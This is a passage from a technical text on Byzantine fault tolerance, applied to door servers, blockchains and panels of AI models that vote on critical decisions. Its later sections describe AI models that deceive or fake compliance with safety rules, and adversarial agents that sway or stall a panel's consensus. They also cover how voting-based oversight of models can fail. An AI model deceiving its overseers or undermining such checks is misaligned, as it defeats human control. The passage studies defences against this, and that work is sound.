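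Later experiments partly support both sides. In the NASA experiment, voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of only about four on average. In a flight-control experiment with stricter development rules and more testing, the factor was 13. Bishop attributes the better result mainly to the programs having fewer faults in common. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

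Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and that conclusion has survived the criticism. Their tenfold excess is not a constant that an assessor can apply to other systems.

### The effective number of independent nodes

A common way to summarize dependence is to ask how many independent nodes a group is worth. If r is the average correlation between the failures of two nodes, the effective number is

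n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The correlation, r, is 0 for nodes that fail independently and 1 for nodes that always fail together. Ten nodes with an r of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 independent nodes, and a larger group with the same correlation is never equivalent to more than ten.

The formula comes from the variance. The share of faulty nodes in a correlated group varies from month to month as much as it would in a smaller, independent group whose size is the effective number. The effective number is therefore a good guide to how precisely a group's share of faulty nodes reflects the underlying fault rate.

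The effective number of nodes is a poor guide to the chance of exceeding a fault bound, because it is calculated from r, the average correlation between pairs of nodes, and exceeding the bound takes f + 1 faulty nodes. Suppose 100 nodes each have a 1% chance of being faulty, and more than 33 must fail to exceed the bound. In one system, the nodes are in ten racks of ten, and each rack fails as a unit, independently of the others. In the other, the correlation comes from a single event that hits all 100 nodes. Both systems can have an r of 0.091 and an effective number of ten. The first system exceeds the bound only if at least four racks fail, which has a probability of 0.0002%. In the second, the probability of exceeding the bound is about 0.09%, more than 400 times as high.

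Knight and Leveson's data show the same weakness. The average correlation across all pairs of their 27 programs is only about 0.02, so by this measure they were equivalent to about 18 independent programs. Among 18 independent programs of the same average quality, three or more would fail together about once in 3.5 million tests. Among the actual 27, three or more failed together 704 times in a million tests. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

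An assessor with records of joint failures should therefore count how often more than f nodes failed at once. If there are too few such events to count, a model that explicitly includes a shared event is safer than an effective number.

### What testing can establish

Records often contain no joint failures. If a joint failure has probability q in each trial, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − q)^N, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/N. After N trials without a joint failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below about 3/N. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N, which agrees with Littlewood and colleagues' figure of 4,600 failure-free trials to show that a failure probability is no worse than one in 1,000.

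Three million test swipes without a joint error would show that such errors affect fewer than one swipe in a million. The test swipes must resemble real use and include rare cases in their true proportions, because programs are likely to fail together on those cases. If testers find and fix a bug, it is safer to restart the count from zero, because the fix may have introduced another bug.

Some shared causes, such as bad updates and power failures, depend on elapsed time rather than the number of swipes. Under the rule, confirming that they disable all the door servers in no more than 0.1% of months would take 3,000 months, or 250 years, without such an outage. Records from many similar installations can shorten this period, but only if shared failures at one installation are independent of those at the others. A hundred universities that install the same update on the same day provide much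 less evidence than 100 separate trials.

Testing the versions separately cannot establish a low joint failure rate either. If two programs have each passed 3,000 tests, each probably fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Multiplying the two bounds gives a joint failure rate below one in a million only if the programs fail independently, which is in doubt. Without that assumption, the tests support a bound of only one in 1,000.

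Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, worked out the consequences for aircraft and other systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours. Suppose three versions of a flight program run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run. If they fail independently, a system that votes on their results has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

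Testing cannot narrow this range enough. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

Shorter tests can be misleading. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence implies that a given pair will fail together once in ten billion hours. Suppose joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely find none, and the tester might conclude that the versions were independent and rate the system as several hundred times more reliable than it is. By the 3/N rule, the tester can conclude only that joint failures occur less often than about once in 290,000 hours.

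Experiments can therefore refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot confirm it for systems this reliable. Researchers also cannot measure dependence in ordinary programs and extrapolate to better ones, because nobody knows how dependence changes as programs improve. In their 2000 paper, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set one at a time. The advantage of voting first shrank from 19-fold to sevenfold, then rose as high as 92-fold. Across the six operating conditions in the NASA data, the advantage ranged from twofold to 64-fold and was smallest where the individual programs were most reliable.

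Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept requirements modest enough to test or give up confirming reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. Their argument applies to statistical evidence and does not exclude mathematical proof, which SIFT's designers had chosen in the 1970s for the same reason. A proof that the software meets its specification would rule out many shared bugs, but any mistake in the specification would still affect every version.

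## Judging the risk when an attacker chooses the faulty nodes

The university's door servers could run for five years without a false reply, and then somebody who wants to get into the building could compromise two of them in one night. Past failure rates cannot predict this. An attacker who needs two faulty servers will not stop at one, and will probably start with the two that are easiest to break into. *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Sousa, Neves and colleagues, 2006) points out that engineers can study accidental faults because they occur at random, whereas an adversary can shape the distribution of malicious faults at will.

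The assessor therefore has no reliable value of p for the binomial formula. They can instead estimate how much it would cost to corrupt f + 1 nodes, how long it would take, and whether anyone would gain enough to make it worthwhile.

### The cost of f + 1 nodes

The cost depends mainly on how much of the work on one node carries over to the next. If the first node costs A to corrupt and a share s of that work carries over to each later node, then f + 1 nodes cost

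A(1 + f(1 − s)).

Suppose breaking into the first door server costs an attacker $100,000. If none of that work can be reused on the other servers, corrupting two of four servers costs $200,000, and corrupting four of ten costs $400,000. If the servers run the same software and 99% of the work can be reused on each additional server, the costs are $101,000 and $103,000, so having six more servers adds only $2,000 to the cost of the attack.

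Frank and colleagues note that attacks often compromise whole classes of machines. Azure Confidential Ledger and the key recovery service of the messaging app Signal use Intel or AMD processors with special security features. Researchers regularly find flaws in these features, and a single flaw may expose every node that relies on them.

When nodes differ in how much they cost to compromise, the risk depends on the cost of the cheapest set of f + 1 nodes rather than f + 1 times the average. The estimate should account for any way to compromise several nodes at once. For example, if one administrator's password opens three of the servers, the attacker needs only one theft or bribe to control all three. The estimate can also suddenly become useless if somebody publishes a working attack.

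The time an attack takes depends on whether the attacker can work on all the nodes at once. Suppose each server holds out for a year on average, success comes at a random moment, and nothing carries over. With no repairs, the average time until f + 1 servers are corrupt is:

| Nodes | Attacked one at a time | All attacked at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (f = 1) | 2 years | 7.0 months |
| 7 (f = 2) | 3 years | 6.1 months |
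| 10 (f = 3) | 4 years | 5.7 months |

If a single server under attack lasts a year on average, the first of four servers attacked at once falls after three months on average, and the second falls four months later. Extra nodes delay a burglar who has to visit each site in person, but they help an attacker whose program tries passwords on every server at once.

### False identities

In a network that anyone can join, an attacker may not need to break into anything, because one computer can sign up under many names. Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that no large system can prevent it under realistic conditions unless an authority vouches that different identities belong to different participants.

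Without an authority, two newcomers can prove that they are separate computers only by doing something that one computer could not do. For example, the system could send each newcomer a random number and ask for two more numbers to put before and after it, so that the hash of the whole string ends in a given number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work, but checking the answer takes only one hash.

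The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with ρ times as much computing power can pass as ρ participants. If 100 honest participants have one ordinary computer each, an attacker with the power of 50 computers can obtain 50 of the 150 identities, one more than the 49 Byzantine faults that a system of 150 nodes can tolerate. All participants must also solve their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to solve one puzzle after another and obtain an unlimited number of identities.

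Letting existing members vouch for new ones gives an attacker more ways to gain identities. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker who already has ten identities can admit any number of others. Even one weak computer can gain extra votes if members test newcomers at different times. In a network of 100 honest members, it can present a different name to each group of ten and gain ten accepted identities. If every faulty participant did this, a system that tolerates faults in a third of its identities could tolerate faults in only a thirtieth of its participants.

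Douceur proved these results for a network that delivers every message on time, so a real network would be no easier to protect. He also warned that some systems depend on an authority without making this obvious. For example, the storage system CFS identified nodes partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organizations that allocate addresses. A proposed privacy feature for IPv6 would have removed much of that protection. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers by the defence they proposed and found that about half either recommended certification or offered no solution.

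The university can avoid the problem by keeping a fixed list of four servers and their keys, as long as no single person can change it. Blockchains such as Ethereum have no such list, so they weight votes by the amount of money deposited, and splitting a deposit among a thousand accounts brings no extra votes.

If honest validators have deposited H and an attacker adds A, the attacker's share is A/(A + H). This reaches one third when A is half of H, and two thirds when A is twice H. Roughly 18 million ETH was staked on Ethereum in May 2023. If honest validators had owned all of it, an outsider would have had to deposit another 9 million ETH to stop finality, or 36 million to finalize a chain alone.

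Frank and colleagues mention the idea that people with more stake are more trustworthy because they have more to lose if the system fails. This does not apply to an attacker who gains votes by stealing validators' keys or taking over a company that runs validators for thousands of customers, because the money at risk belongs to other people. Even an attacker who buys the stake can withdraw the money later unless the protocol confiscates it, so this confiscation, called slashing, is part of what makes such an attack expensive.

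### Random committees

Some systems have too many members for everyone to vote on every decision, so they pick a committee at random. If an attacker controls 25% of a large population, the number of corrupt committee members follows the binomial distribution with p = 0.25. This is true even though the attacker chose which members to corrupt, because the committee is drawn at random.

A committee of 100 can tolerate 33 Byzantine members, and a committee of 1,000 can tolerate 333. The binomial sum gives the chance of exceeding each limit:

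| Committee | Average number corrupt | Standard deviation | Too many | Chance of too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 4.3 | 34 or more | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 13.7 | 334 or more | 0.00000017% |

The limit on corrupt members is about two standard deviations above the average for a committee of 100 and about six for a committee of 1,000. A system that drew a new committee every minute would exceed the limit about every 36 minutes with committees of 100, and about once in 1,100 years with committees of 1,000. These results are sensitive to the assumption that the attacker controls 25% of the population. If the attacker controlled 30%, a committee of 1,000 would have too many corrupt members 1.1% of the time.

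The calculation holds whichever members the attacker corrupts, as long as the attacker chooses them before the draw and cannot influence it. It fails if the attacker can see the committee before choosing. Controlling 25% of a population of 10,000 means corrupting 2,500 members, but an attacker who waits for the draw can defeat a committee of 100 by corrupting 34 of its members, or 0.34% of the population. A committee of 1,000 raises that number to 334, but the one-in-600-million odds no longer apply.

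Algorand, the committee-based blockchain mentioned earlier, deals with this by keeping the draw secret. Each account's owner combines the account's private key with a public random value to find out whether the account is on the next committee. An account's chance of selection is proportional to the money in it. Committee members publish proof of their selection with their votes, so an attacker can identify them only after they have voted, when a new committee is taking over.

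Even with a secret draw, an attacker who seizes a member's computer after the vote could sign a second, conflicting vote if the computer still had the signing key. Members therefore need single-use keys that they erase before sending their votes. A secret draw also does not help if a bug in widely used software lets the attacker corrupt a third of the population at once.

*Probabilistic Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Avelãs, Heydari and colleagues, 2024) describes ProBFT, a protocol that uses random selection without a standing committee. It follows the same steps as Castro and Liskov's protocol, but each node sends its votes to a random sample of the others. In a system of n nodes, a node needs votes from only about 2√n of them. With 100 nodes, that is 20 votes, compared with 67 in Castro and Liskov's protocol. Each sample is somewhat larger than the number of votes needed, for example 34 nodes,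 to make it likely that enough votes arrive.

Each node computes its sample of recipients from its private key, the current leader's term number and the type of vote. The recipients can check the sample, so a corrupt node cannot direct its votes at a chosen victim. It also cannot predict which nodes the correct nodes will contact. Any correct node that sees two conflicting proposals signed by the leader stops voting and sends both to everyone else.

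Avelãs and colleagues prove that the leader's best attack is to split the correct nodes into two equal groups, send each group a different proposal, and have all the corrupt nodes support both. Even then, the chance of conflicting decisions shrinks exponentially with √n. They calculate that if each node sends its votes to a sample of nodes 1.7 times the number of votes needed, ProBFT reaches agreement with high probability and sends 18–25% as many messages as Castro and Liskov's protocol, depending on the size of the system. The saving is smaller with 100 nodes, where each node sends its votes to 34 others and ProBFT sends about 34% as many messages.

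This result assumes that the attacker picks the corrupt nodes at the start and that message delays do not depend on the sender. The first assumption matters a lot. If 20 of 100 nodes are corrupt and each has a random sample of 34, only about seven of them can send a vote to any particular victim. An attacker who knew the samples in advance could corrupt 20 of the roughly 34 nodes that have the victim in their sample, and all 20 could then send it a vote in that round. ProBFT is therefore a good choice where corrupting a node takes much longer than reaching a decision and the attacker cannot read private keys ahead of time.

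### Scheduled repair

An attacker with enough time will corrupt f + 1 nodes of a system that nobody repairs. Waiting for signs of an intrusion is risky, since a corrupt node can behave normally until the attacker controls f + 1. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov therefore restore every node on a schedule, whether or not it seems faulty.

A hardware timer on each node periodically interrupts whatever is running and starts a small recovery program from memory that an intruder cannot change remotely. The node reloads its software and replaces the keys it uses to authenticate messages, so that an intruder who copied the old keys cannot use them to impersonate it. It then compares its data with the other nodes', using a tree of hashes to find the damaged or outdated parts, and fetches replacements for only those. A separate security chip holds the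 node's permanent private key and signs messages without revealing it.

Recovery must not itself cause too many faults, so no more than f nodes recover at once. A recovering node keeps taking part in the protocol because it may be healthy and the others may need its vote. Recovering all 3f + 1 nodes takes at most four rounds, so the interval between one node's recoveries must be at least four times the length of a recovery, plus a margin for busy periods.

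The fault bound then applies to any period of length

T_v = 2T_k + T_r

instead of the system's whole life. Castro and Liskov call T_v the window of vulnerability. T_r is the longest time between a node becoming faulty and recovering, and T_k is the longest time between changes of keys. The keys matter because a node may combine votes that it received at slightly different times, from nodes that were corrupt at different times. If each door server recovers every six minutes, takes a minute to do so and changes its keys every minute, T_r is seven minutes and the window is nine. In Castro and Liskov's tests with four nodes, windows of two to ten minutes had little effect on response times.

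For the four door servers under simultaneous attack, repair makes an enormous difference if every intrusion has to start from nothing. Without repair, two servers are corrupt after seven months on average. If the administrators restored all four together every month, this would take about 2.4 years, and with daily repairs about 61 years. (A single server would still fall after a year, because repair does nothing to delay the first intrusion.)

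### Systems that run out of correct nodes

In *How Resilient are Distributed f Fault/Intrusion-Tolerant Systems?*, Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo (2005) question whether scheduled repairs can be relied on under attack. They call a system exhaustion-safe if every run ends before f + 1 nodes have failed. An asynchronous system cannot guarantee this if an attacker can corrupt f + 1 nodes in a limited time, because its runs can last indefinitely. Repairs could keep delaying the failure of f + 1 nodes, but in an asynchronous system they may start late or take too long.

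Their example is an attack on CODEX, a service that splits a private key into shares, stores them on different servers and periodically replaces them. An attacker needs f + 1 shares from the same period to rebuild the key. One adversary moves through f + 1 servers, slowing their clocks so that they do not replace their shares, and then cuts their links to the rest of the system. A second adversary can then visit these servers one by one, copy the shares and rebuild the key. The attack stays within the asynchronous model, which allows for slow clocks and delayed messages.

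The remedy proposed in the 2006 paper is to divide each node in two. The main part can remain asynchronous, while a small, protected part with reliable timing carries out the repairs. Sousa and colleagues prove that the number of faulty nodes never exceeds f if

T_P + T_D + T_π < T_exh.

Here T_P is the longest time between the starts of consecutive repairs, T_D is how long a repair takes once all the nodes involved have started, and T_π is the largest difference between their starting times. T_exh is the shortest time in which an attacker could corrupt f + 1 nodes. If the first three are 60, 9 and 1 minutes, an attacker must need more than 70 minutes to corrupt two door servers.

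Castro and Liskov had already acknowledged that repair requires some assumption about timing. In their system, an intruder cannot change the rate of a node's hardware timer without physical access, which blocks the slow-clock part of the CODEX attack. Flooding the network can still prolong a recovery and lengthen the window of vulnerability, so the nodes time each recovery and alert an administrator if it takes too long. The alert is a reasonable safeguard if somebody is on duty to respond, but it is weaker than a guaranteed time limit.

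The condition on T_exh is also hard to meet if repairs leave the original weakness in place. Suppose the door servers all have the same security hole, and the attacker needs three months on average to find it but only a minute to use it. Restoring a server from a clean copy removes the intruder but also restores the hole. After the first break-in, the attacker can corrupt the other servers within minutes, so daily repairs would not delay the attack at all.

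Repair therefore works best when it also changes what the attacker has to break. Castro and Liskov suggest generating a differently scrambled version of the software at each recovery, or restricting what a server accepts after finding its data corrupted. They concede that scrambling does not resist attack for long, but if recoveries are frequent, it only has to last until the next one. They also recommend giving the servers different operating systems, locations and administrators, so that an attack on one is less useful against the others.

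## Applying fault bounds to panels of AI models

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes treating an untrustworthy AI model like a Byzantine node. For a critical decision, an operator would run 3f + 1 models on the same input and act only when a quorum of 2f + 1 agreed. A panel of four models could then tolerate one that was mistaken, compromised or deceptive.

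The main argument for applying fault bounds to panels of AI models is that no existing method makes a single model trustworthy. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusals with carefully worded prompts. Adjusting a model's parameters usually blocks only a few kinds of bad behaviour. Mathematical verification does not scale to large models and gives statistical assurance at best. Models may also pretend to follow safety rules. It therefore seems wiser to assume that any model can fail and to build a system that survives the failure.

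The models should differ in architecture, training data, hardware and preferably vendor, so that one flaw does not affect them all. They should also run in isolation, so that a faulty model can influence the outcome only through its vote. The Space Shuttle is the precedent for both ideas. Four of its computers ran the same software and voted out any whose output differed from the others', while a fifth ran independently written software in case the other four shared a bug.

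Tolerating one fault takes about four times as much computing power as running one model, and collecting votes adds delay. Sending personal data to every model may also conflict with privacy laws that require organizations to use as little such data as possible. deVadoss and Artzt concede that models with a shared bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision", so they want panels to supplement other safety work.

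### Who counts the votes

The 3f + 1 requirement applies only to some panels. It arises because faulty nodes can send conflicting messages to different nodes while the network delays messages. Models can't send conflicting messages if one trusted program puts the question to each of them and counts the answers. In that case 2f + 1 models are enough, because f + 1 correct answers always outnumber f wrong ones. A panel of three can therefore tolerate one wrong answer.

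The counting program is now a single point of failure. An operator who worries about that can replicate it on 3f + 1 ordinary servers without using 3f + 1 models, since the number of servers recording votes need not match the number of models casting them.

The same distinction affects the quorum. For five models and one fault, deVadoss and Artzt suggest acting when three or four models approve. Three approvals are enough if a single trusted counter tallies the votes. If the models exchange votes, they need four, the same number the five door servers needed.

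### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Consensus protocols make nodes agree on a result, which may still be false. This matters little for door servers, because every correct server looks up a card in a list and finds the same entry. A model on a panel has to make a judgement, which can be wrong even if the model follows the voting protocol perfectly.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a request to let a software account change a live system that it could previously only read. Several AI validators examine the same evidence. Each signs one vote on time, and a quorum approves the request, even though the request breaks a rule that keeps parts of the system separate. No validator is Byzantine in the usual sense, and the protocol has met all its guarantees.

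No rule based only on who voted and how can prevent a panel of models from accepting an invalid request that its models mistakenly approve. Suppose a rule accepts some set of votes for a valid request. If the models mistakenly cast the same votes for an invalid request, the rule has to accept that too, because the votes are its only input. Guaranteeing correctness requires something more, such as a program that can check the answer, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest models will approve the same invalid request.

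He and Yu work out the consequences of such a limit. Let f be the number of Byzantine models, e the largest number of honest models that wrongly approve an invalid request, and u the largest number of honest models that fail to approve a valid one. A quorum of q out of n models then has to meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that an invalid request cannot get enough votes
- 2q − n > f, so that two conflicting requests cannot both pass
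- q ≤ n − f − u, so that a valid request can still pass.

The second condition is the usual requirement that quorums overlap. It does not contain e, because an honest model that is mistaken still votes only once.

With four models, one of them Byzantine, and a quorum of three, the conditions allow e to be one but require u to be zero. The panel can therefore block an invalid request even if one honest model wrongly approves it, but it can stall on a valid request if one honest model wrongly rejects it. Six models with a quorum of four can tolerate one Byzantine model along with two wrongful approvals and one wrongful rejection by honest models. A designer who counted the two wrongful approvals as Byzantine faults would have f = 3 and need ten models.

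The weak point is that e and u are hard to know. They are limits that hold with a stated probability for particular models on a particular kind of task, and He and Yu suggest measuring them again about every 30 days and whenever a model changes. Even a careful measurement may not hold against an attacker who chooses the questions and can look for ones that mislead most of the panel.

The accountability methods described earlier also can't detect honest mistakes, since no model signs conflicting votes. deVadoss and Artzt suggest restarting or isolating a model that the others often outvote. This would remove a broken model, but it could also remove the only model that detects a problem.

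### Correct models that disagree

State machine replication relies on deterministic programs, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even copies of one model can disagree. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested several models on about 750 scenarios from strategic games, running each scenario five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same decision all five times in 92.7% of scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash in 85.8% and GPT-5 in 61.4%. In 4.9% of scenarios, no single decision appeared in three or more of GPT-5's five runs.

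Different models disagree more often. Lenz Research found that pairs of leading models gave the same verdict on 53% to 75% of a set of claims, depending on the pair. The highest agreement was between two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, one with web search and one without.

Free text is even harder to vote on, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that agreement in classical protocols requires values that are identical byte for byte. They built a protocol that compares the meaning of models' explanations as well as their verdicts, and tested it against attackers who kept the right verdict but corrupted the reasoning. Honest explanations varied so much that a filter based on similarity of meaning could not separate them from the attacks. Restricting the format of the answers reduced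 the variation among honest explanations about twentyfold and made the attacks stand out.

Their protocol also had a flaw in its voting rules. Five of the eight honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". Two attackers also voted "support", creating a five-all tie that the published tie-breaking rule resolved in favour of "support". Five votes also met the protocol's quorum of 2f + 1, so the verdict favoured by a minority of honest agents received a valid certificate. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote. A quorum of seven, the smallest safe size for ten nodes and two Byzantine faults, would also have prevented it.

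A panel should therefore vote on a short list of options, such as "approve" and "refuse", rather than on essays. deVadoss and Artzt similarly suggest reducing outputs to a common set of actions or labels.

### A new fault count for every question

If a wrong answer counts as a fault, an AI model can be faulty on one question and correct on the next. The number of faults in a panel of models then depends on the question, so no fixed f describes the panel. A door server, by contrast, stays working or broken for hours or days, so an operator can count the broken ones. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) states that the usual one-third bound becomes probabilistic when AI models act as validators, and lists the right way to generalize it as an open problem.

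The binomial formula gives a first estimate of how often a panel would have too many wrong models to reach a correct quorum. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro disagreed on 47% of the claims in the study by Lenz Research. If each claim has only one right verdict, at least one of the two models was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least 23.5%. In a panel of four models with that error rate, two or more would be wrong on about 24% of claims even if their errors were independent. On those claims, the panel would either fail to reach a quorum of three or reach one on a wrong verdict. Models are much more accurate on many other tasks, so a panel's fault tolerance depends on the questions it receives.

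*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) correctly argues that simple majorities are not enough because models' errors are correlated. It also says that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures. This is wrong because the bound holds for any f faulty nodes, even if they conspire.

### Matching the voting rule to the harm

Requiring a quorum before acting is cautious only if doing nothing is safe. In the self-driving car that deVadoss and Artzt describe, five modules classify an object on the road. Four identify a harmless plastic bag and vote to continue, while the fifth identifies a person and votes to brake, so the car continues. They present this as a success because the object in their example is a bag. If it were a person whom only one module had recognized, the votes would be the same and the car would not brake.

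Continuing to drive is the dangerous choice here, so it should need more votes than braking, which should be the default. As the paper later discusses, a majority rule can miss a hazard that only one specialized module detects, while acting on every alarm lets one faulty module stop the car.

The trade-off is easy to calculate when a trusted program counts the votes. If going ahead takes k votes out of n, it takes k wrong models to cause a harmful action and n − k + 1 to cause a needless stop. For four models this gives:

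| Rule for going ahead | Votes needed | Wrong models that cause a harmful action | Wrong models that cause a needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the votes | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Majority, or two-thirds supermajority | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Any model can veto | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With four models, a strict majority and a two-thirds supermajority both require three votes. With the car's five modules, a majority is three and a supermajority is four. Under either rule, four mistaken modules could cause the car to hit a pedestrian. If any module could veto a decision, all five would have to be mistaken for that to happen.

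The best rule depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a needless stop, and on how errors are distributed. Suppose each of four models misjudges 5% of situations, independently of the others, and 1% of situations are dangerous. Replacing the three-vote rule with a veto reduces the chance of going ahead in a dangerous situation from 0.048% to 0.0006%, but increases needless stops from 1.4% to 18.5% of safe situations. The veto is worthwhile only if a harmful action is at least 36,000 times as bad as a needless stop.

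Suppose instead that each model is wrong half the time in one situation out of ten and never wrong in the rest. The average error rate is still 5%, but the veto reduces harmful actions from 3.1% to 0.6% of dangerous situations and increases needless stops only from 6.9% to 9.4% of safe ones. The veto is worthwhile if a harmful action is at least 99 times as bad as a needless stop. A veto is therefore much easier to justify when models tend to fail in the same situations, which is also when a majority vote protects least.

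A veto lets an attacker who controls one model stop everything. An operator can limit this by using different rules for different actions. deVadoss and Artzt suggest unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. A car could also respond in stages, slowing down when one module sees a person and braking hard when two do.

### Leaving the agreement to the models

Some designs have no vote counter, so the models must agree on an answer by talking to each other. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether they can. Each honest agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer any particular result. In every round, all the agents announced a number with a short justification, read the others' announcements, and voted on whether to stop. Each run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or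 after 50 rounds. A consensus was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

Only 41.6% of 600 games without an adversary ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded in 67.4% of games, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Warning the agents that adversaries might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

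When there are no adversaries, an ordinary program would solve the game in one round by having every agent adopt the smallest number announced. The failures therefore come from letting each model improvise its own rule, not from the difficulty of the task.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games with each number. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate. Nearly all the additional failures were games that ran out of time, and the agents still rarely agreed on an invalid result. In classical terms, the adversaries damaged liveness much more than safety. The standard bound covers up to three adversaries in these groups, since 11 nodes can tolerate three Byzantine faults but 12 cannot tolerate four, so the agents were failing well within the bound.

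The experiment used only two small models from one family and a single adversarial strategy. Adversaries had to send the same message to everyone, so they could not equivocate, and the results probably understate what an adversary could do to these models. The results also provide little evidence about how much better a stronger model would do.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a classical remedy in a similar game with 15 honest agents. Before each agent read the others' numbers, an ordinary program discarded the B highest and B lowest, where B was the number of adversaries. Without this filter, agents often failed to agree even when the number of adversaries was within the classical bound, and more rounds did not reliably help. The filter raised agreement to about 100%. It also worked when it discarded more numbers than necessary. With four adversaries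 and the filter set for six, the agents agreed in all ten trials, compared with two out of ten without it.

The filter also kept working beyond the classical bound, but this does not refute the theorem. Anand and Pappas instructed the adversaries to push towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes, and did not tell them about the filter. They acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. They also used a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and ran only 10 to 30 trials per setting. Trimming works for numbers because they can be ordered from lowest to highest, but it has no obvious equivalent for choosing between two plans.

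Newer models are better at reaching consensus. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes games in which 36 agents had to settle on red or blue. Everyone earned something if all 36 chose the same colour, but half earned more from red and half from blue. Each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. Six older open models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 129 of 180 (71%). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games in which the agents could not send messages and the network consisted of tight clusters with few links between them. It succeeded in 86% of the other 150.

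None of these games included an adversary, so they do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol can tolerate Byzantine faults. Jones and colleagues say it succeeded partly because it more readily gave up its preferred colour and followed the majority of its neighbours. That helps when any agreement will do, but it could be harmful on a safety panel, where a model that detects a pedestrian should not change its vote to match the others.

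### Votes weighted by confidence

Giving more weight to confident models might keep an expert from being outvoted. deVadoss and Artzt suggest researching this, since a radar should count for more than a camera in fog. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system in which each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. They report that it answered every question correctly with six of seven agents Byzantine, far beyond the classical limit of two.

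The result depends on an unusual meaning of "Byzantine", since the six agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, not attackers. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. The perfect scores also required a separate program, trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. When agents stated their own confidence instead, the group was right on only 20–40% of the safety questions. The experiment shows that confidence can help identify a competent model among weaker ones, but it is not evidence that the system can tolerate six agents that deliberately give wrong answers.

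Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the same method with adversaries that claimed complete confidence in wrong answers. Four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries worked on problems from a mathematics competition. After six rounds of discussion, most of the honest agents had the right answer on only 10% of the problems. The figure rose to 93.3% with an alternative method, in which each agent scores the other agents' answers itself, ignores the worst, and then revises its own.

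This is strong evidence against trusting a model's self-reported confidence. But all four honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, so a simple majority vote at that point would have been right every time, by four votes to three. Both methods therefore made the group worse. Discussion helped some weaker models in other tests by Lee and colleagues, but for a panel of strong models it mainly gave the adversaries a chance to change correct answers.

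Discussion is easier to justify when no single model has all the facts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. After discussion, the majority chose correctly in about 85% of cases when the agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, but in 17–36% with other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

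If possible, an operator should therefore give every model all the evidence and collect their votes before showing them one another's answers. The modules in a car cannot always share evidence this way, because a camera and a radar detect different things. When they cannot, the car's voting rule should give a module more weight on hazards that the others cannot detect.

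## Measuring how often AI models fail together

A panel of four models with f = 1 reaches the right verdict as long as no more than one model is wrong. To judge such a panel, an operator has to measure how often two or more models are wrong on the same input, and how often at least three give the same wrong answer, which is enough for a quorum. If the only options are "approve" and "refuse", three wrong models always agree. With more options, they may give different wrong answers, and the panel stalls instead.

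Studies of AI models more often report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs. As with servers that share racks, this average does not determine how often a panel fails. In an invented example, two panels of three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In both panels, every model is wrong on 20 questions and every pair is wrong together on ten, so the pairwise statistics are identical.

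| Number of questions | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| One model wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Two models wrong | 0 | 30 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
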